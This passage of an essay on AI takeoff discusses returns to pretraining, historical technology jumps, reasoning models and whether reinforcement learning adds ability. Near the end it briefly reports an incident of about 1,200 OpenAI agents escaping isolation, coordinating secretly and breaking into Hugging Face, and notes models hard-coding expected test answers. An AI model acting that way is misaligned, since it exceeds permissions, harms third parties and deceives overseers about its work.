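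Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many improvements that were each useful. Researchers who rediscover it should therefore see gains along the way. The commenter conceded that one of those improvements might still account for most of the total gain. Another reply compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through cruder machines that worked, but anyone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

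The evolutionary argument is good evidence that useful weaker versions exist. The steam engine example shows why researchers might skip them, particularly if they learn by copying the brain. Language model developers have not skipped them, since they had to sell or demonstrate each generation to pay for the next.

### Smaller steps

Slower gains from pretraining also remove a source of sudden jumps. At 15 index points for each tenfold increase in compute, each of the hundredfold scale-ups up to GPT-4 added about 30 points, and users received the whole gain on one day. GPT-6 Astra's training run, about three times the size of GPT-4.5's by Nesov's method, adds about seven points at that rate, or about five if returns are a third lower. The clearest break in the trend since GPT-4, at Claude Mythos Preview, may also reflect an unusually large increase in compute.

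The rest of the progress comes from improvements in data, RL and algorithms, which developers can release as they finish them. The total gain from many improvements is more predictable than the gain from one, because the individual errors partly cancel. If a single improvement typically differs from its expected size by 100%, the sum of n independent improvements of similar size typically differs from its expected total by 100%/√n, which is 20% for 25 improvements.

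The averaging fails if a few improvements are much larger than the others. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the logarithmic gain to the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes, who also wrote the post on the nature of LLM algorithmic progress, called the usual story of a long tail of small gains somewhat misleading. To the extent that the long tail is real, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and compute, which he doesn't expect a brain-like system to share.

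Even the transformer was a modest jump by the standards of this debate. Estimates of its advantage over the previous design range from about sevenfold to 77-fold, equivalent to two to four years of software progress at a rate of threefold a year.

### Jumps in other technologies

Jumps do happen in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for them in the history of technology. The group collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). For each case it pursued, it chose a measure, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, gathered past data, and decided whether progress had looked linear or exponential. It then calculated how many years early each new record arrived. A jump counted if it was worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and was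 "large" if it was worth at least a hundred. The group also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

| | More than 10 years | 100 years or more | More than 10 years, robust | 100 years or more, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust ones came from ten events. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

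AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper limit. The two AI trends were the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image-recognition errors, which AlexNet, an influential neural network, reduced in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years, but the image-recognition trend had only two years of data before AlexNet.

The survey constrains forecasts of AI less than its size suggests, because the estimated chance of a jump depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Each trend averaged about 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which implies a 0.3% chance of one during a three-year takeoff. But about 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which implies a 13% chance if ten successive models set records during takeoff. Davidson's estimate of a 6% chance of a jump of more than ten years' progress around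 the human range is between these figures.

Results also depend on which curve researchers fit to the earlier data. In 1858 the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. The sizes of earlier warships fit an accelerating curve better, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Measuring jumps in years also misses small ones that would matter a great deal. A two-year jump would fall far below AI Impacts' threshold, but AI capability now grows so fast that such a jump would cover more than half of a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute. At recent growth rates, that gap takes about 3.4 years to cross.

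### Reasoning models as a test

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that the public could use. It scored 5.9 points above the previous record on Epoch AI's capability index. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to June 2024, the record had risen by 3.3 points a year, so the gain equaled about 1.8 years of progress at that rate. Because three months had passed since the last record, o1-preview came about a year and a half earlier than that trend implied. At the later rate of 15 points a year, a 5.9-point gain equals about five months of progress.

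The answer again depends on the baseline. Progress was unusually slow in the 15 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole period before April 2024 is closer to 8 points a year, and at that rate the gain is worth about nine months. All of these figures are far below ten years.

Later scores can help distinguish a one-off jump from a change of slope. If o1-preview was a one-off jump, the record score should have resumed rising by 3.3 points a year from its new level. If it marked a change of slope, scores should lie near a line that starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points in June 2024 and rises 15 points a year.

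| Model | Release | Index score | Predicted by a one-off jump | Predicted by a change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 136 | 136 | 133 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 137 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 139 | 147 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | 141 | 157 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 142 | 163 |

The one-off jump fits poorly, underestimating GPT-5's score by 11 points and Astra's by 25. The change of slope predicts every model's score to within about five points, partly because Epoch AI estimated the slope of 15 points a year from many of the same models. The remaining gaps are more informative. All five models score two to five points above the line, so reasoning models may have brought a jump worth two to four months on top of the faster growth.

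The early history of reasoning models also suggests a small jump in capability and a change in the rate of progress. OpenAI sold the first version even though it was weak by later standards, and the full o1 gained another six points three months later. Ord estimates that by October 2025, developers had raised RL compute about a millionfold from a tiny starting level. They were applying a new idea to existing hardware, as one would expect from the argument for sudden jumps, but fully exploiting it still took about a year.

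This is decent evidence for Christiano's view, but it comes from a fairly modest change of paradigm. Reasoning models are pretrained models with further training, so they started with all their predecessors' capabilities. A replacement for pretraining would have to match all of those before anyone preferred it.

### What would make a change abrupt

Such a replacement could arrive abruptly if it needed little compute. Byrnes's system would run on one graphics card at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Astra's training cluster has 100,000 chips, each running at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by Nesov's figure, so it could run 250,000 copies as soon as the method worked.

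In Greenblatt's scenario, the first version would need much more compute. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the compute of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 at the time. A system 1,000 times less efficient would need 3 × 10²⁶, about a third of Nesov's estimate for Astra's run. Training it is therefore already affordable, and running it would be the larger obstacle. If it were also 1,000 times less efficient to run, the same cluster could support only 250 copies. That is too few to speed up research much, so the developer would have to spend years making it more efficient.

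A sudden jump also requires that weaker versions of a technology be of little use. Early aircraft kept improving, but they couldn't affect the record for delivering a military payload across the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend for that record, although aircraft speed records had no jump of ten years until 1956. Jet-powered cars faced no such threshold. Their arrival raised the growth of the land speed record from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour each year, but no record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend.

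A new AI paradigm would resemble the jet car if people could use it for some tasks while it was still poor at others, and the aeroplane if it had to do a whole job before anyone wanted it. Strong language models make the aeroplane case more likely because, as Byrnes notes, a new paradigm will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do things that language models can't. Diminishing returns to pretraining would help weaker versions of a rival find users earlier, because the standard a rival must beat stops rising where language models stop improving.

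If a laboratory kept a new method secret, progress could look sudden to outsiders even if it had been gradual inside, because they would see only the finished system. But Byrnes expects publication to make takeoff faster, because far more people would then work on the method. A secret team of 15 would need two years to do the 30 person-years of research he expects, while thousands of researchers sharing their results might need weeks. He thinks a deliberate slowdown would gain months at best, and only if one group were far ahead and kept its algorithms very well hidden.

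The search for a successor is fairly open so far. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes three start-ups that have each raised around $1 billion or more: AMI Labs and World Labs, which build models that simulate how the world behaves, and Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build systems that learn from experience without imitating people. Their combined funding is less than 0.5% of the four largest cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026. The head of another world-model company calls today's world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents" and thinks they need much more data, which suggests that they are weak now but will improve with scale. World models already help train self-driving cars, so they have commercial uses long before they rival language models.

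The large laboratories are also looking for new paradigms. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If an idea is missing, the laboratory most likely to apply it at scale already has the chips and a strong language model to combine it with. Greenblatt expects that combination to smooth the transition. Byrnes doubts that it would work, because he thinks a brain-like system would learn worse if it also learned by imitation.

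## Passing human level with and without human data

Byrnes's doubts about imitation also apply to today's language models. Pretraining teaches a model to produce what people would have written, so its skill might level off near human level, however much compute developers add. On this view, flattening returns are an early sign of this limit, and takeoff would stall around human level unless AI could learn from its own attempts.

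### What perfect imitation would give

Pretraining lowers cross-entropy, which is smallest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability it has in the data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that reaches this minimum cannot outperform the best expert in its data, if each expert is equally likely to have supplied any example. Such a model is the average of the experts, so its score is the average of theirs. For example, if three chess players find the best move in 60%, 50% and 40% of positions, a model that imitates all three perfectly finds it in 50%.

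The assumption of equal shares does not hold for real text. Doctors write most medical text and lawyers write most legal text, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes on each subject can surpass every individual in breadth of knowledge. Within each field, though, the model still stops near the level of the people who write about it.

### Chess models that outplay their training games

Developers can also make a model choose its most probable outputs more often by lowering its "temperature". The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of ten bad moves 6%. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 82% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. This works like a vote among the players in the data, because it favors the move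 they most often agree on over their scattered mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small transformers on the moves and results alone, without the rules or a view of the board, and left out all players above a chosen rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

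At a temperature of 0.001, two models reached a rating of about 1500, although one was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other only on games by players rated up to 1300. A player with a 200-point advantage scores about 76% on average, so these are clear gains. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some.

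A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' choices varied too little. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who blunders at random, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who blunders. A majority vote cancels random blunders but keeps any misunderstanding that most voters share. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low-temperature sampling removes errors, and they see no evidence in these results that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

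### Predicting can take more skill than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model must factorise the product to predict the primes. Scientists can run an experiment and then write up the results, but a model must predict those results without running it. Predicting a person's mistake also takes more insight than making it.

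Commenters on the post mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. Some rejected Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", partly because the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular network will reach.

For takeoff, how strongly pretraining rewards superhuman foresight matters more than whether it does so at all. Suppose one token in 10,000 reports the outcome of an experiment, and predicting it perfectly would cut the loss on that token from 5 to zero. The average loss would fall by 0.0005, less than a thousandth of the loss of OpenAI's latest models on its own code. The reward is therefore weak while easier improvements remain. Pachocki's prediction that small gains near the minimum loss bring large increases in ability would make sense if mostly hard inferences like these were left.

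A model that could spot an author's mistake would still reproduce it when asked to continue the text, because pretraining rewards it for predicting what the author wrote. Developers need another kind of training to get the model to use that ability in its output.

### Learning from its own attempts

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, learned the game of Go without any human games. Its training repeated a short cycle:

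1. A neural network, which starts with random weights, looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. The program uses the network to search through possible continuations, then picks the move that looks best after the search. It plays better this way than the network does alone.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself, and the rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of the game.
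5. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle starts again.

After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver's team also trained a similar network on human games from an online Go server, most of them between strong amateurs. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught program outplayed it within a day. In Go, then, imitation leveled off well below what learning from experience could reach. AlphaZero, the more general successor, needed four hours of training to master chess, according to Transformer.

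In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI will have to learn mainly from its own experience to go beyond what people know. New theorems and inventions are by definition missing from existing human data.

The reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with one important difference. A program that plays itself always has a winner to learn from, because its opponent is exactly as strong as it is. A language model that attempts a very hard problem may fail every time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why this stops learning under GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO gives each attempt in a group the score

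A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r across the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training favours whatever the successful attempts did. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

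If RL only makes a model reliable at what pretraining already taught it, the gains from RL will run out once the model gives its best answers every time. Diminishing returns to pretraining would then limit RL too. If RL adds new abilities, those diminishing returns matter much less.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL only draws out ability the base model already has. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one RL training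 run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On one benchmark, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how RL can raise a model's score with one try per problem but lower it with 256. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time therefore scores 5% with one try and almost 100% with 256. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and cuts it to zero on the other, it scores 45% with one try and 50% with 256.

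Wang and colleagues nevertheless think RL creates new abilities, because small gains on single steps multiply over a long solution. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it solves the problem 17% of the time. The team trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain was close to the product of the success rates on its steps.

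The disagreement is partly over what counts as an ability. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion attempts, whereas one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it once in seven or eight. The weaker model can solve the problem in principle, but too rarely for any developer to use. For the long tasks that matter in takeoff models, making existing skills reliable is nearly as useful as adding new ones.

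A better way of sampling might even replace RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied the idea of low-temperature sampling to whole answers, favouring those with the highest overall probability under the base model. Without any training, their method matched a leading RL method on single attempts. The result has held up poorly on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the method improved a small model by about two points on an easier mathematics benchmark, against 13 for RL, and gave no consistent gain on the AIME competition. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained a base model to reproduce the sharpened probabilities directly, and found noisy gains that depended on the model and the task.

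Zhang, Lu and colleagues also traced most of the RL gain to a small share of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the model's first-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, inserting the RL model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts, this combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model.

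This fits the view that the base model already had most of the skill. But pretraining had not taught it when to use the steps it had learned. The few borrowed tokens changed what followed so much that answers became nearly twice as long, and using the base model's own top choices at the same positions recovered little of the gain beyond the opening word.

The clearest counterexample to Yue and colleagues is *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which turned an old puzzle game into a new programming language that pretraining could not have covered. On one family of puzzles, a small model failed all 128 attempts, and training with pass-or-fail rewards did not help. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to pass-or-fail rewards after a short warm-up. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, and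 then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

It is less clear how far such skills transfer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a number puzzle and found that the models could also solve larger puzzles and ones with unfamiliar structures. Sun and colleagues saw similar transfer to harder and combined versions of a programming task, but their models kept failing when the solution needed an unconventional idea. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark of mathematical problems, accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings after RL.

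Cai and colleagues used a teacher to get past the barrier. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of the model's ability, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed RL. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts 9.8 percentage points above the base model's, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

Together, these experiments suggest that the limit Yue and colleagues found is specific to one way of doing RL. The experiments used small open models, so they don't show how much RL adds at the scale of the largest laboratories. Each way past the limit also had a drawback. A teacher has to know the answer, so this method can't help once a model has passed every available teacher. Partial credit works only on tasks that someone can divide into parts and check, which is easy for a program but hard for a theory.

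### Results beyond expert level

In mathematics, the best evidence is the OpenAI model that, by Pachocki's account, began to solve open problems. Nobody had published solutions that the model could copy, and mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found themselves. The result shows that models trained partly on human data can pass experts on some problems, but OpenAI has not separated the contributions of pretraining and RL.

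Cyber security skill also has a clear test, since an attack either succeeds or fails. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The break-in shows the advantage of numbers, because few criminal groups could assign so many skilled people to one target, but it does not show that any one agent was better than the best human attackers.

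AI systems have also surpassed experts at some AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues cite systems that found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety problem, and others that predicted more accurately, in some situations, which research ideas would work. Yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cyber security long before it is superhuman in general.

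Success in persuasion can be measured by whether someone changes their mind or gives money. But every attempt needs a person to persuade, so a model cannot practise millions of times overnight as it can with equations. Simulated listeners would allow faster practice, though a model trained on them might learn only what works on them.

### Plateau, pause or neither

How soon a model learns whether it succeeded does much to determine what happens near human level.

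| Type of task | What decides success | Likely course near human level |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, code with tests | a program, within seconds or minutes | no plateau |
| AI research | experiments, within minutes to months | short pauses |
| Biology, physical engineering | experiments in the real world | pauses of months or years |
| Essays, strategy, ethical judgement | people's opinions | plateau possible |

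In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, said that RL could reach expert performance "given the right feedback loop". He thought researchers had conclusively shown this only in mathematics and competitive programming. He expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, because more of the steps in scientific work can be checked. Models sometimes pass even clear-cut tests by finding the expected answers and writing them into the program instead of solving the problem.

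When people judge a model's work, the model can learn to produce better work than they could, since most readers can recognise a better novel than they could write, but it cannot reliably improve beyond the quality they can recognise. Douglas adds that people are poor judges and tend, for example, to be swayed by an answer's length. Training on their opinions may therefore produce work that pleases them more without being better.

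The length of a pause depends on how many attempts a skill requires, how long each one takes, and how many can run at once. Suppose a model needs 100,000 attempts. One-minute program tests spread across 1,000 machines would take under two hours, while one-week experiments spread across 1,000 laboratories would take almost two years. Learning more from each attempt would shorten both times.

A ceiling at the level of the best people would not lengthen takeoff as Davidson defines it, since full automation only requires AI to match people at every cognitive task. A ceiling at the level of the average writer would lengthen it, because tasks in the bottom row of the table could keep AI below 100% automation for years, even as it far surpassed people at others.

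If AI researchers stopped getting smarter, better software would add only more copies of them, and the software feedback loop would accelerate only if r is above 1, as most of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are. In that case, millions of fast researchers, none better than a human expert, could still speed up progress. Such a ceiling is less likely in AI research than in most other work because many of its results can be checked, except perhaps when choosing which questions to pursue.
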